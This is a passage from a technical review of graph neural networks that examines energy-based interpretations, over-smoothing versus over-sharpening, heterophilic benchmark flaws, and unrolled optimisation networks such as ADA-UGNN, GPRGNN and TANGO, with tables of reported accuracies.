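to the energy. The first part is μ times the Dirichlet energy of z. When μ is positive, lowering E reduces differences between neighbours in that combination of features. When μ is negative, lowering E increases them. Di Giovanni and colleagues compare this to particles that attract or repel each other along the edges.

One network can smooth some combinations of features and sharpen others. Suppose W swaps two features, so its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalue is 1 for the sum of the features and −1 for their difference. Neighbours therefore become more alike in the sum and less alike in the difference, although no entry of W is negative.

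The second part of the expression, −μ‖z‖², does not involve the graph. For positive μ it decreases as the features grow, so a layer can make the differences between neighbours smaller relative to the size of the features while the features grow. The ordinary Dirichlet energy then rises even though the signal's shape becomes smoother. To separate shape from size, Di Giovanni and colleagues divide the Dirichlet energy by ‖F‖², which gives a value between zero and the highest graph frequency, λmax.

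The three-paper example shows the difference. The table applies five layers F ← F + μÃF to S = (1, 0, 0), with a single feature and τ = 1.

| Signal | Values at the three papers | Dirichlet energy | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five layers with μ = 1 | (13.0, 11.1, 5.4) | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| Five layers with μ = −1 | (0.48, −0.76, 0.45) | 1.17 | 1.17 |

With μ = 1 the Dirichlet energy grows almost thirtyfold, but the normalised energy falls to less than a tenth of its initial value. With μ = −1 the middle paper takes the opposite sign to its neighbours, and the normalised energy is close to its maximum of 7/6.

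### Over-smoothing and over-sharpening

Each residual layer multiplies the part of the signal at frequency λ, in the combination of features with eigenvalue μ, by

1 + τμ(1 − λ)

After many layers, the part with the largest factor dominates. Write μ₊ for the most positive eigenvalue of W and μ₋ for the most negative. Attraction amplifies the lowest frequency most, by 1 + τμ₊ per layer. Repulsion amplifies the highest frequency most, by 1 + τ|μ₋|(λmax − 1). For a linear network that uses the same symmetric W in every layer, Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that, for almost every input:

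- if μ₊ > |μ₋|(λmax − 1), the network over-smooths, and each node's features become proportional to the square root of its degree;
- if μ₊ < |μ₋|(λmax − 1) and |μ₋| < 2/(τ(2 − λmax)), the network over-sharpens, and the features take the shape of the highest-frequency eigenvector.

The extra condition in the second case limits the step size. In the three-paper example with τ = 1, |μ₋| must be below 2.4. If μ₋ = −3, the factors at the three frequencies, from lowest to highest, are −2, −0.5 and 1.5. The lowest frequency dominates because the layer overshoots, and the signal flips sign at every step.

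The graph also affects whether smoothing or sharpening dominates. In the example, λmax − 1 is 1/6, so the negative eigenvalue must be more than six times as large in magnitude as the positive one. Without self-loops, the row of three papers is bipartite and λmax − 1 equals 1, so the negative eigenvalue only has to be larger in magnitude. Self-loops therefore make sharpening harder, because a node would be moving partly away from its own value.

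Over-sharpening usually loses as much information as over-smoothing. With μ = −1, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both lead to outputs proportional to (0.214, −0.350, 0.214). The exception is a graph whose highest-frequency pattern matches the labels, such as a bipartite graph with one class on each side. When Di Giovanni and colleagues trained a residual network and a standard GCN on such a graph, with each node linked to every node of the other class, the residual network over-sharpened and the GCN over-smoothed.

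The GCN failed there because it has no residual connection. A linear layer without one, F ← τÃFW, has the factor τμ(1 − λ), so the lowest frequency dominates on any connected non-bipartite graph, as in SGC. This holds whatever the sign of μ, because a negative eigenvalue μ only flips the sign of the whole signal at each layer. With μ = −1, the factors in the example are −1, −1/2 and 1/6.

This result weakens Zhang and Zhao's suggestions that negative eigenvalues would help on heterophilic graphs and that the additional terms in a GCN's objective let it do more than smooth. In the linear case with a shared symmetric matrix, neither the negative eigenvalues nor the additional terms prevent over-smoothing, because repulsion depends on a node's previous features, which the GCN's step size cancels.

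A residual connection alone is not enough to sharpen differences either. Di Giovanni and colleagues examined simplified linear versions of three earlier networks that treat depth as continuous time, and proved that the highest frequency cannot dominate the features in any of them. In one, PDE-GCN, the weight matrix has the form KᵀK, which cannot have a negative eigenvalue. In another, GRAND, attention averages each feature across neighboring nodes without mixing different features, and every node converges to the same values.

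### What survives with activation functions

Applying an activation function σ to the whole update, before the residual connection adds it to F, changes the update's direction, so the process is no longer a gradient flow. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that in continuous time E still never rises if Ω and W are symmetric and σ never changes the sign of its input. Under these conditions, each feature either moves in the direction that lowers E or stays still, so E cannot increase.

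The signal may not change at all. With one feature, μ = −1, S = (1, 0, 0) and ReLU, for example, the proposed update is −ÃS = (−0.5, −0.408, 0). ReLU sets every entry to zero, so the signal stays the same at every layer. The theorem holds, but differences are not sharpened. More generally, a layer that adds the output of ReLU cannot lower a feature, so it can push neighbours apart only by raising one of them.

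For separate layers the guarantee is weaker. The theorem allows the energy to rise by at most κ times the squared size of the step, where κ is the most positive eigenvalue of the energy's quadratic part, or zero if there is none. It follows from the calculation in the proof that, with ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent or no activation function, the energy cannot rise if τκ is at most 2. With Ω = 0, κ is at least |μ₋|. The linear networks that Di Giovanni and colleagues trained had τ = 1, and |μ₋| was 3.07 on Texas, 3.61 on Squirrel, 3.72 on Chameleon and 3.89 on Pubmed. On at least these four graphs, nothing guarantees that the trained layers lower their own energy, though they may still do so.

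There are no exact results about deep limits in the non-linear case. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove only that the Dirichlet energy never decreases in continuous time if Ω and W are the same diagonal matrix with no positive entries, so repulsion persists in this special case.

In *Early-Exit Graph Neural Networks*, Di Francesco, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) add a non-symmetric matrix without making the energy rise. Their networks let each node stop updating once its prediction is confident, so features must remain useful at every depth. Each layer combines a symmetric matrix W, for attraction and repulsion, with an antisymmetric matrix Ω that helps preserve information over many layers. By the theorem on symmetry, this cannot be a gradient flow. But the activation functions make the Ω term non-negative before the layer subtracts it, and then set any negative update to zero. The Ω term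 can thus slow or stop a change that lowers the energy but cannot cause one that raises it. They also found that standard networks with residual connections still did not work reliably at large depths on the Texas dataset.

### Accuracy on nine graphs

Di Giovanni and colleagues compared a GCN with two networks that have residual connections and symmetric weights. One is linear between its encoder and decoder, and the other has activation functions. They searched over depths of 2, 4 and 8 layers. The MLP figures come from another group's earlier paper, and the table includes them only for the heterophilic graphs.

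| Graph | Edges within a class | GCN | Linear residual network | Non-linear residual network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 11% | 60.8% | 80.5% | 84.9% | 80.8% |
| Wisconsin | 21% | 51.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Cornell | 30% | 59.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Actor | 22% | 30.0% | 33.7% | 35.1% | 36.5% |
| Squirrel | 22% | 42.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 28.8% |
| Chameleon | 23% | 62.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 46.2% |
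| Citeseer | 74% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 76.8% | – |
| Pubmed | 80% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.5% | – |
| Cora | 81% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% | – |

Both residual networks beat the GCN on every graph, by 20 to 33 points on Texas and Wisconsin. Requiring symmetric weights did not visibly hurt performance. But because the GCN lacks the residual connection, comparing the residual networks with it does not separate the effect of repulsion from the simpler benefit of keeping a node's own features. The comparison lacks a control that uses the same residual network with W restricted to positive eigenvalues.

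GRAND is a rough substitute, since it keeps a node's own features but can only smooth. It scored 75.7% on Texas and 79.4% on Wisconsin, closing most of the gap between the GCN and the residual networks. On Cornell it scored 82.2%, higher than either residual network. The MLP also beat both residual networks on Wisconsin, Cornell and Actor. As with TWIRLS, the gain over the GCN on these graphs probably comes mainly from doing less damage to the node features.

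Squirrel and Chameleon are better evidence for repulsion because the graph clearly helps on these datasets. GRAND reached 40.1% on Squirrel and 54.7% on Chameleon, well below the residual networks. However, the GCN baseline varies between comparisons. In a second comparison, Di Giovanni and colleagues used a GCN result from the same earlier paper as the MLP result. That GCN reached 53.4% on Squirrel, higher than both residual networks in the table. A fuller version of their own network, with a diagonal Ω and a connection to the input, reached 58.7%. They warn that results on these tasks are very sensitive to tuning and can be "very poor indicators" of how well a network handles heterophily.

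### What the trained weights did

The eigenvalues of the trained W give a more direct test. The ratio μ₊/|μ₋| was 0.68 on Squirrel and 0.71 on Chameleon, where repulsion was stronger, and 2.43 on Pubmed and 9.58 on Cora, where attraction was stronger. Di Giovanni and colleagues highlight these four graphs and give the eigenvalues for the other five in their appendix. The next table includes the ratios calculated from those eigenvalues. All the figures are for the linear residual network.

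| Graph | μ₊/\|μ₋\| | Normalised energy before the layers | Normalised energy after the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Wisconsin | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| Cornell | 1.80 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Actor | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Squirrel | 0.68 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Chameleon | 0.71 | 1.86 | 1.21 |
| Citeseer | 4.27 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed | 2.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Cora | 9.58 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

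Attraction was stronger on three of the six heterophilic graphs, so the ratio does not depend only on the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. The MLP outperformed this network on Wisconsin, Cornell and Actor, so how the network used the edges there may have made little difference to the training loss.

The normalised energy fell on all nine graphs, including the four highlighted ones. The layers made the features smoother relative to their size even where repulsion was stronger, though by much less on Squirrel (17%) than on Cora (81%). This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the limit of many layers and requires repulsion to overcome the factor λmax − 1. When Di Giovanni and colleagues increased the depth, the normalised energy went to zero on seven of the graphs and to its maximum on the other two. But the ordinary Dirichlet energy rose across the trained layers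 on all nine graphs, by a factor of 1.3 to 27.

The sharp differences on Squirrel and Chameleon appear to have come from the encoder, a trained network that processes each node separately before the first layer. On a graph without self-loops the average frequency is exactly 1, so a random signal has a normalised energy of about 1. The encoder's output had an energy of 1.77 on Squirrel and 1.86 on Chameleon, so training had already produced a signal far rougher than a random one before any message passing. The layers preserved most of this contrast, and would probably have preserved less without repulsion, but the evidence shows that they smoothed the features gently rather than sharpening them.

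### Trouble with the datasets

Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that more than half the nodes in each of Squirrel and Chameleon are duplicates, which greatly weakens the evidence from these graphs. In Squirrel, for example, 48 nodes have the same 15 neighbours and exactly the same monthly traffic, which determines a node's class. Copies appear in both the training and the test data, so a network can classify a test node by matching its neighbours to those of a training node. GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, was 74.9% accurate on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% on the other nodes.

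Removing the duplicates changed the ranking. FSGNN, the best network on the original Squirrel, fell from 68.9% to 35.9%. A GCN scored 39.5% on the cleaned Squirrel, about three points more than a network without access to the edges. On the cleaned Chameleon the difference was about four points, within the variation between runs. Platonov and colleagues did not test the networks of Di Giovanni and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of those networks' advantage came from the duplicates.

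Besides their small size, another problem with Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin is that their classes are very unequal in size, and one class in Texas has a single member. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) adds that many comparisons lack proper tuning and that only some heterophilic datasets are truly challenging.

The original puzzle also arises on newer datasets. Platonov and colleagues assembled five new graphs, and standard networks do well on the most heterophilic of them. Its nodes are the words of Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire, and its edges join words that follow each other or depend on each other grammatically. The task is to predict each word's syntactic role, and only 5% of edges join words with the same role. A GCN was 73.7% accurate and GraphSAGE 85.7%, compared with 65.9% for a network that ignored the edges.

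One reason is that neighbours can differ in a predictable way. An adjective often stands next to a noun, so knowing one word's role helps predict the other's even though the two roles differ. Platonov and colleagues measure this by the share of uncertainty about a node's label that knowing a neighbour's label removes. That share is 11% on this graph and at most 4% on the other four.

The standard networks that Platonov and colleagues tested, including the GCN, all had residual connections. The best ones also gave a node's own features and its neighbours' features separate weights. Making this change to GAT raised its accuracy on the word graph from 80.9% to 88.8%. Separate weights allow a layer to subtract the neighbours' features from the node's own, so we would expect this gain if repulsion is useful. But they also allow many other operations, and Platonov and colleagues did not examine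 which ones the trained networks used.

### GPRGNN and its free filter

GPRGNN can increase differences without changing the weight matrices. Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, started from APPNP, which combines the results of successive propagation steps with fixed positive weights, and let training choose those weights:

output = Σ γₖÃᵏf(X), for k from 0 to K

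GPRGNN multiplies the component at frequency λ by Σγₖ(1 − λ)ᵏ, a polynomial with free coefficients and, in the experiments, degree K = 10. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* that such a filter is still ordinary message passing, with one propagation step for each degree of the polynomial. The linear residual network above also applies polynomials, but only of the form (1 + τμ(1 − λ))ᵐ after m layers, with a different μ for each combination of features. GPRGNN applies a single polynomial to all features, but that polynomial can take many more shapes.

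Chien and colleagues prove that non-negative weights that add up to 1 give a low-pass filter if at least one weight after the first is positive. Weights with alternating signs, γₖ = (−a)ᵏ with a between 0 and 1, give a high-pass filter when K is large. With a = 1/2 and many steps, the factors at the three frequencies in the example approach 0.667, 0.800 and 1.091, and the input (1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.824, −0.148, 0.024).

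Training does produce such weights. Chien and colleagues tested this on random graphs with two classes, controlling how often edges joined different classes. When the graph was heterophilic, the learned weights switched back and forth between positive and negative. The weights also switched signs on Squirrel and Texas, but were all positive on Pubmed and on Photo, the co-purchase graph.

The effect on accuracy varied by dataset. GPRGNN scored 49.9% on Squirrel and 67.5% on Chameleon, compared with 34.8% and 51.9% for APPNP. On Texas, GPRGNN scored 92.9%, an MLP 92.3% and APPNP 91.2%, and on Cornell APPNP did slightly better than GPRGNN. Chien and colleagues call APPNP inadequate for heterophilic graphs because it always smooths, but it can smooth very little. Their search over α included 0.9, which gives a smoothing weight of only 0.11 and makes APPNP behave almost like an MLP.

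GPRGNN's advantage on the Wikipedia graphs did not appear in other evaluations. Di Giovanni and colleagues, using different data splits, report only 31.6% for it on Squirrel and 46.6% on Chameleon. On the five new graphs of Platonov and colleagues, it beat the network without edges only once. Its weaker results there may come partly from the extra layers and normalisation in the baseline networks.

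### What "denoising" means when differences earn a reward

In Zhang and Zhao's account, GPRGNN and APPNP share an objective, but alternating weights do not fit it. They produce a filter that rises with λ, while the minimiser's factor, 1/(1 + cλ), falls, so the filter does not approximate the minimiser even with extra steps.

Another objective fits the high-pass filter exactly. With γₖ = (−a)ᵏ and no limit on the number of steps, the output minimises

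‖F − S‖² + a·tr(FᵀÃF)

because setting the gradient to zero gives F = (I + aÃ)⁻¹S, whose series has these weights. The new penalty equals ‖F‖² − tr(FᵀLF), so the Dirichlet energy now appears with a minus sign. The result is still a compromise between the input and a preference about the signal, but the preference is for neighbours that disagree. If this is denoising, the noise is whatever linked nodes have in common.

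In *BernNet*, He, Huang and colleagues (2021) ask more generally which filters can come from an objective with a fidelity term. They let the penalty give each frequency any non-negative weight, which ensures that the objective has a minimum. The filter must then multiply each frequency by a factor between 0 and 1. They call filters with negative factors ill-posed and note that GPRGNN can learn them. They restrict their own network's coefficients to rule these filters out.

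The upper limit is stricter than necessary. A factor h corresponds to a penalty of 1/h − 1, and the fidelity term ensures a minimum whenever this penalty is above −1, which is true for every positive h. In the example, the factor of 1.091 gives a penalty of −0.083, a small reward for the highest frequency. Such an objective can therefore amplify differences, but it cannot reverse a component's sign or remove it entirely.

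The energy of Di Giovanni and colleagues allows a similar compromise if it includes the input. With Ω = ωI and V = −I, the minimiser multiplies frequency λ by

1/(ω − μ(1 − λ))

in the combination of features with eigenvalue μ. Setting ω = 1 + c and μ = c recovers 1/(1 + cλ), and setting ω = 1 and μ = −a gives the high-pass filter above. A minimum exists when ω is larger than both μ₊ and |μ₋|(λmax − 1). Within these limits, a single network can smooth some combinations of features and sharpen others while staying close to its input in all of them.

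The linear residual networks in the experiments had Ω = 0 and V = 0. Their energy has no minimum, because scaling up any signal with negative energy lowers the energy further. As with the GCN, there is no particular signal to recover. How far the features move depends on the size of the weights and on the depth, which Di Giovanni and colleagues chose by search.

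## What can a person read off a network designed from an objective?

Researchers fitted most of the objectives so far to existing networks. A designer who starts from the objective can decide in advance what each learned parameter is for, such as controlling how strongly to smooth a node or where a filter should cut off. The trained values may not do those jobs, though, and few papers check a trained network to see whether they do. The best case is ADA-UGNN, which Ma and colleagues built to show that their derivations could lead to new networks.

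### A smoothing weight for every node

ADA-UGNN starts from the denoising objective with a separate smoothing weight Cᵢ for each node:

‖F − S‖² + ½ Σᵢ Cᵢ Σⱼ ‖Fᵢ/√dᵢ − Fⱼ/√dⱼ‖²

where j runs over node i and its neighbours. Apart from the degree scaling, this is the objective that Ma and colleagues used for GAT. Each edge smooths with the average of the weights at its two ends. With the step size bᵢ = 1/(2 + Σⱼ(Cᵢ + Cⱼ)/dᵢ), a gradient step is

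Fᵢ ← 2bᵢSᵢ + bᵢ Σⱼ (Cᵢ + Cⱼ)Fⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ)

If every Cᵢ equals c, this is APPNP with α = 1/(1+c). Otherwise, nodes differ in how much of their own input they keep.

The weights come from a small formula:

Cᵢ = s · sigmoid(h(vᵢ))

As in APPNP, an ordinary neural network f scores every node for each class. The vector vᵢ holds the variance of each class score over node i and its neighbours. A single trained layer h turns these variances into one number, which the sigmoid maps to a value between 0 and 1. The upper limit s is a hyperparameter that Ma and colleagues chose from 1, 9, 19 and 29.

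This is much easier to interpret than GAT. The network computes the Cᵢ once, before propagation starts, so every step uses the same objective. No step can raise that objective, because a node's step size shrinks as the edges around it get stronger. The rule for the weights also has few parameters. On Cora, which has seven classes, h needs only seven weights and perhaps an offset, and a reader could tell from their signs whether disagreement about a class makes the network smooth less.

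A single Cᵢ can still mislead, because smoothing also depends on the neighbours' weights, so a node with a weight of 0 can still be smoothed. If the middle paper in the row of three has a weight of 0 and the other two have 19, the coefficient of the middle paper's own input is 0.14 in each step. It would be 1 if all three weights were 0, and 0.05 if all three were 19.

### Do the weights track the labels?

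If the learned weights Cᵢ work as intended, they should be large for nodes that share a label with most of their neighbours. Ma and colleagues tested this by correlating each node's Cᵢ with the share of its neighbours that have the same label. The correlation was strongly positive on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, even though the network was trained on only a small part of the labels. It held on the original graphs and after Mettack had changed up to 25% of the edges, and it was generally stronger under heavier attacks.

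Part of this correlation would appear under any rule that smooths less as the variances rise, even one set by hand. When a node's neighbours belong to other classes, a decent classifier f gives them different scores, which raises the variances. Training did have to learn to smooth less, rather than more, as the variances rise, but measuring what else it contributed would require comparing this correlation with the one between the raw variances and the labels.

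The stronger correlation under attack has a similar weakness. In the original graphs, most nodes share a label with nearly all their neighbours, so the share of same-label neighbours varies little from node to node. Mettack adds edges between classes, which makes that share vary more. This would tend to raise the correlation even if the rule that sets the weights stayed the same, though Ma and colleagues think it helps the network learn better weights.

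Accuracy is firmer evidence. Ma and colleagues divided the test nodes into a low group, where at most half of a node's neighbours share its label, and a high group containing the rest. BlogCatalog in the table is a social network of bloggers.

| Dataset | Low group: APPNP | Low group: ADA-UGNN | High group: APPNP | High group: ADA-UGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 43.9% | 51.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
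| Coauthor-Physics | 38.0% | 43.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Pubmed | 41.1% | 44.4% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Cora | 38.4% | 40.2% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| BlogCatalog | 89.7% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Flickr | 81.8% | 83.0% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

Accuracy in the low group rose on all ten datasets tested, while accuracy in the high group changed by less than one point on each. The objective predicts this pattern, since a network that can smooth less around unlike neighbours should gain there and hardly anywhere else. The two networks differ only in the Cᵢ, so the comparison isolates their effect. The effect on overall accuracy is small. On Coauthor-CS, the group figures imply that only about 9% of test nodes are in the low group, so a gain of almost eight points there raises overall accuracy from 91.7% to 92.3%.

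In the same experiments, APPNP beat the GCN on nine of the ten datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because repeated gradient steps get closer to the minimiser than a GCN's single step. But APPNP also adds the input back at every step, has no weight matrices between steps, and can collect information from further away. Its largest leads over the GCN, of 20 to 21 points, were on BlogCatalog and Flickr. By the same calculation as for Coauthor-CS, about 72% of BlogCatalog's test nodes and 91% of Flickr's are in the low group. On such graphs, APPNP more likely does better because it preserves each node's own scores.

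A fairer test would fix α and change only the number of steps. The depth experiments of Klicpera and colleagues come close to this. In them, ten-step APPNP was about as accurate as the exact solution, so getting very close to the minimiser does not seem to matter much.

### Graph unrolling networks

*Graph Unrolling Networks* (Chen, Eldar and Zhao, 2020) addresses denoising in the literal sense, recovering clean node values from noisy measurements. It unrolls half-quadratic splitting, an algorithm for objectives whose penalties are hard to minimise directly. The algorithm makes a separate copy of each penalised quantity, adds a penalty on the squared difference between copy and original, and minimises over one group of variables at a time. Each of these smaller problems is fairly easy to solve.

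Chen and colleagues use it to build two networks, GUTF and GUSC. Like Elastic GNN, GUTF penalises absolute differences across edges. GUSC assumes that the clean signal is a sparse signal, one with few non-zero entries, that a graph filter has spread over the graph. Both networks replace the algorithm's fixed graph filters with trainable ones. A small neural network sets each edge's weight from its two nodes' positions, which come from the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix.

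The training is unusual because it needs no clean signals. The networks are trained to reproduce their noisy input, so copying it would bring the loss to zero. Chen and colleagues compared the output during training with both the noisy and the clean signal. The network quickly learned the part of the input that follows the graph and never fit the noise, so its output ended up close to the clean signal.

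GUTF and GUSC did well on smooth signals. For one noisy signal on a simulated graph of 500 nodes, the squared error relative to the size of the clean signal was 0.045 for GUTF and 0.049 for GUSC, compared with 0.062 for GAT, 0.067 for a GCN and 0.078 for the solution of the ordinary denoising objective. With 1,000 signals to learn from, both new networks had an error of 0.023, compared with 0.070 for the ordinary objective. They did worse on the number of taxi pickups at Manhattan intersections in a single hour, where an older filter bank had an error of 0.180, GUTF 0.266 and GUSC 0.324. The paper compares errors but not parameter counts.

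These networks are tied less closely to their objectives than they appear to be. Chen and colleagues used one layer in their main experiments, and the published algorithms start from zero. In GUTF, the thresholding step, which represents the penalty on differences, therefore receives a signal of zeros and returns zeros. In GUSC, the thresholding step produces a result that only a second layer would use. A one-layer version of either network is thus a linear filter with learned edge weights, and the penalty the network is named after has no effect on the output.

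Two other findings suggest that the penalties matter little. Going from one layer to five hardly changed GUSC's error, and a fixed threshold did as well as a trained one or slightly better. (With one layer the threshold should make no difference, so that experiment may have used more layers or slightly different code.) The gains probably come from the edge weights, but Chen and colleagues do not report what these looked like after training.

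### A transformer that fills in pixels

A transformer is a network built around attention, usually between all parts of its input. *Interpretable Lightweight Transformer via Unrolling of Learned Graph Smoothness Priors* (Do, Eftekhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) derives a small transformer for restoring images with missing pixel values. The pixels are the nodes of a graph, and the objective is to find the pixel values x that minimise xᵀLx while keeping the known pixels fixed. This constraint replaces the fidelity term.

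One version unrolls the conjugate gradient method, which combines each new gradient with the previous direction. The other penalises absolute differences and unrolls the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which works with copies of variables and keeps a running total of the mismatch between them. Training sets the step sizes, the momentum and the weight ADMM puts on that mismatch.

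After each group of solver steps, the network rebuilds the graph. A small convolutional network (CNN) gives every pixel a feature vector fᵢ, and the weight of an edge is

exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)ᵀM(fᵢ − fⱼ))

divided by the total over the edges at pixel i, where M is a learned matrix that determines which feature differences count. This has the form of an attention weight, with a negative distance as the score. The solver then does the averaging, so the network does not need the large matrices with which a standard transformer computes its scores and outputs.

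The table shows results for demosaicking, which reconstructs a colour photograph from the readings of a camera sensor that records one colour per pixel. Quality is measured in decibels, and higher is better. RSTCANet is a transformer, listed in two sizes, and the last row is the ADMM algorithm without any training.

| Method | Parameters | McM images | Kodak images | Urban100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
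| Unrolled, squared differences | 323,410 | 36.09 | 37.88 | 33.60 |
| Unrolled, absolute differences | 323,435 | 36.59 | 39.11 | 34.01 |
| RSTCANet-B | 931,763 | 34.85 | 38.75 | 32.82 |
| RSTCANet-S | 3,162,211 | 35.84 | 39.81 | 33.87 |
| ADMM without training | – | 30.43 | 28.66 | 24.91 |

The better unrolled network beat RSTCANet-S on two of the three sets of images with about a tenth of the parameters. In a second task, filling in pixels that had no colour information, it beat a network with 10.9 million parameters by 0.6 to 0.9 decibels while using 3% as many parameters. Do and colleagues trained all the networks on the same 10,000 small patches, which probably favours small models.

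Training improved the ADMM version by 6 to 10 decibels. The solver has only a handful of parameters per step, so nearly all of the network's 320,000 must belong to the part that builds the graph. Most of the image quality therefore seems to depend on the CNN features, which are the hardest part of the network to interpret. As in TWIRLS, an edge weight shows how close two nodes' features are, and it would be easy to draw the strongest edges on a photograph and see whether they stop at the outlines of objects. The main text of the paper reports image quality, model size and robustness to noise, but includes no analysis of the learned graphs.

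### Two denoisers as a classifier

Yao and colleagues adapted this design to recognise epilepsy in EEG recordings. The signals in two EEG channels often move in opposite directions, so the graph includes negative edges. Each node gets a polarity of 1 or −1, and an edge is negative when it joins nodes of opposite polarity and positive otherwise. Flipping the sign of the signal at every node with polarity −1 then turns the graph into one with only positive edges and the same frequencies.

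On that graph, the objective is to find the signal closest to the input that contains only frequencies below a cutoff. The exact solution keeps every component below the cutoff and deletes the rest, whereas PPNP weakens components gradually. The network approximates this filter with the Lanczos method, which avoids computing all the eigenvectors. It also makes the cutoff slightly soft so that training can adjust it. The network repeats the filter three times, with a new graph and a new cutoff each time.

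Yao and colleagues train one denoiser on healthy people and another on patients, then assign a recording to the class whose denoiser changes it less. The other methods in the table classify the recordings more conventionally.

| Method | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrolled denoisers | 14,787 | 97.57% |
| Tensor decomposition | 18,400 | 88.08% |
| CNN on wavelet features | 143,297 | 95.91% |
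| Transformer | 1,849,771 | 85.12% |
| CNN on spectrograms | 11,533,928 | 99.20% |

In these tests, recordings from the same person could be in both the training and the test data. For people not in the training data, the paper reports an accuracy of 90.06% in its main comparison but 93.68% in two other tables. The best competing method in that test reached 81.76%.

Yao and colleagues' denoisers reach 97.57% accuracy only when the loss includes a term that penalises each denoiser for reconstructing similar recordings from the other class too well. With the squared error alone, accuracy was 81.44%. Yao and colleagues justify the method by arguing that each denoiser estimates the average clean signal given the noisy one, but that argument applies to the squared error and not to the loss that produced their best result.

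The size of this effect is uncertain, though, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies on patients and on healthy people, which the paper reports as 97.67% and 99.32% for the ordinary loss.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the signed graph improved accuracy. On people absent from training, accuracy fell from 93.68% to 84.30% when all edges had to be positive, and to 78.87% when edges could have either sign without consistent polarities. These experiments support the design but do not show what a trained network learned. The paper does not report the three cutoffs or the polarities of the 35 channels, although they are few enough to print and a neurologist could judge whether the pairs of channels with opposite polarities make sense.

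### How much of the solver survives

Shlezinger and colleagues classify unrolled networks by what training can change. In the first design, training adjusts step sizes and similar settings. In the second, it adjusts the objective, and in the third, neural networks replace the solver's steps. A fourth design keeps the solver's step and adds a correction from a neural network. They find "some level of black-box behavior" in the last two designs, although the intermediate results can still be estimates of the answer.

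They also compared all four designs, each with ten steps, on one problem, splitting a large table of numbers into a simple pattern and a few outliers. When the networks had the correct objective, all four did about equally well, although the one that learned only settings had 30 parameters and the one with neural modules had about 10 million. When the objective was slightly wrong, the network that could learn its own version of the objective did best. If this holds more widely, giving up some interpretability is worthwhile only when the designer does not trust the objective.

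Even learned settings can be hard to interpret individually, because different step sizes can produce the same network, as Hosseini showed for polynomial filters. For learned objectives, theory sometimes offers a check. Shlezinger and colleagues report a theorem that if LISTA's output on noiseless data approaches the true code as layers are added, then W₂ must approach I − W₁B and the thresholds must approach zero. One can compare trained weights with this relation, although nothing guarantees that training will satisfy it.

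The grades are rather coarse for graph networks. The review puts the transformer of Do and colleagues among the learned objectives, and ADA-UGNN and the EEG network belong there too. But in ADA-UGNN, the learned part of the objective is just one number per node, which a rule with a few weights computes and which stays the same for every step. In the image and EEG networks, a CNN produces a large part of the objective, and does so again for each new graph. A neural network that sets up the problem can be as opaque as one that replaces part of the solver. ADA-UGNN has this problem too, because its input signal comes from f.

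### Energies that a network learns

Some designers let a neural network define the whole energy. Eliasof, Haber and Schönlieb (2025), in *TANGO*, use one graph neural network, which they call EnergyGNN, followed by an MLP that gives each node a number. The energy V is the average of the squares of these numbers. A second graph neural network proposes a direction in which to change the features, and TANGO removes from it the part that points along the gradient of V. Each layer then moves the features by

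ε(−a∇V + bT)

where T is what remains of the proposal, ε is a fixed step size, and the network computes a and b from the current features, with a between 0 and 1.

Eliasof and colleagues prove that the energy V never rises in continuous time, because the first term lowers it and T moves along its contour lines. They also show that T can speed up the descent. With a suitable T, the two terms together take a step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of V and handles long, narrow valleys much better than gradient descent does. Training may not find such a T.

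Actual layers take finite steps, so the descent guarantee does not automatically apply to them. For V = x² + y², a step of 0.5 from (1, 0) along the tangent to the contour leads to (1, 0.5) and raises the energy from 1 to 1.25. The gradient part of the update may not offset this increase, so descent in a trained TANGO has to be measured unless training imposes it as a constraint.

The energy also restricts the features very little. With 64 features per node, a signal on Cora has 173,312 entries. The gradient of V is one direction in that space, and the second network can move the features anywhere in the 173,311 dimensions perpendicular to it. Where the energy is flat, only the second network's proposal moves the features. Eliasof and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, and it may well improve accuracy.

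A scale based on the solver alone misses whether a person can interpret the objective. TANGO's layers include a gradient step on an energy, but that energy has no fidelity or smoothness term that a person could name. Eliasof and colleagues intend low energy to correspond to solving the task, which can be tested. Since the energy V is an average over nodes, one could check whether the nodes that contribute most to it after the last layer are also the ones the network misclassifies.

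## Do trained networks minimise the objective assigned to them?

A network may not minimise any function even if each of its layers has the exact form of a gradient step. It minimises a function only if that function is the same for every layer and the features after the last layer lie at or near its lowest point.

### What minimisation requires

Yang and colleagues set out the conditions when they compared unfolded networks, whose layers are descent steps on an energy, with implicit networks, which define their output as the fixed point of a single layer repeated for ever. In the notation used here, with the smoothing weight absorbed into T₂, their energy is

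tr((F − S)T₁(F − S)ᵀ) + tr(FᵀLFT₂) + φ(F)

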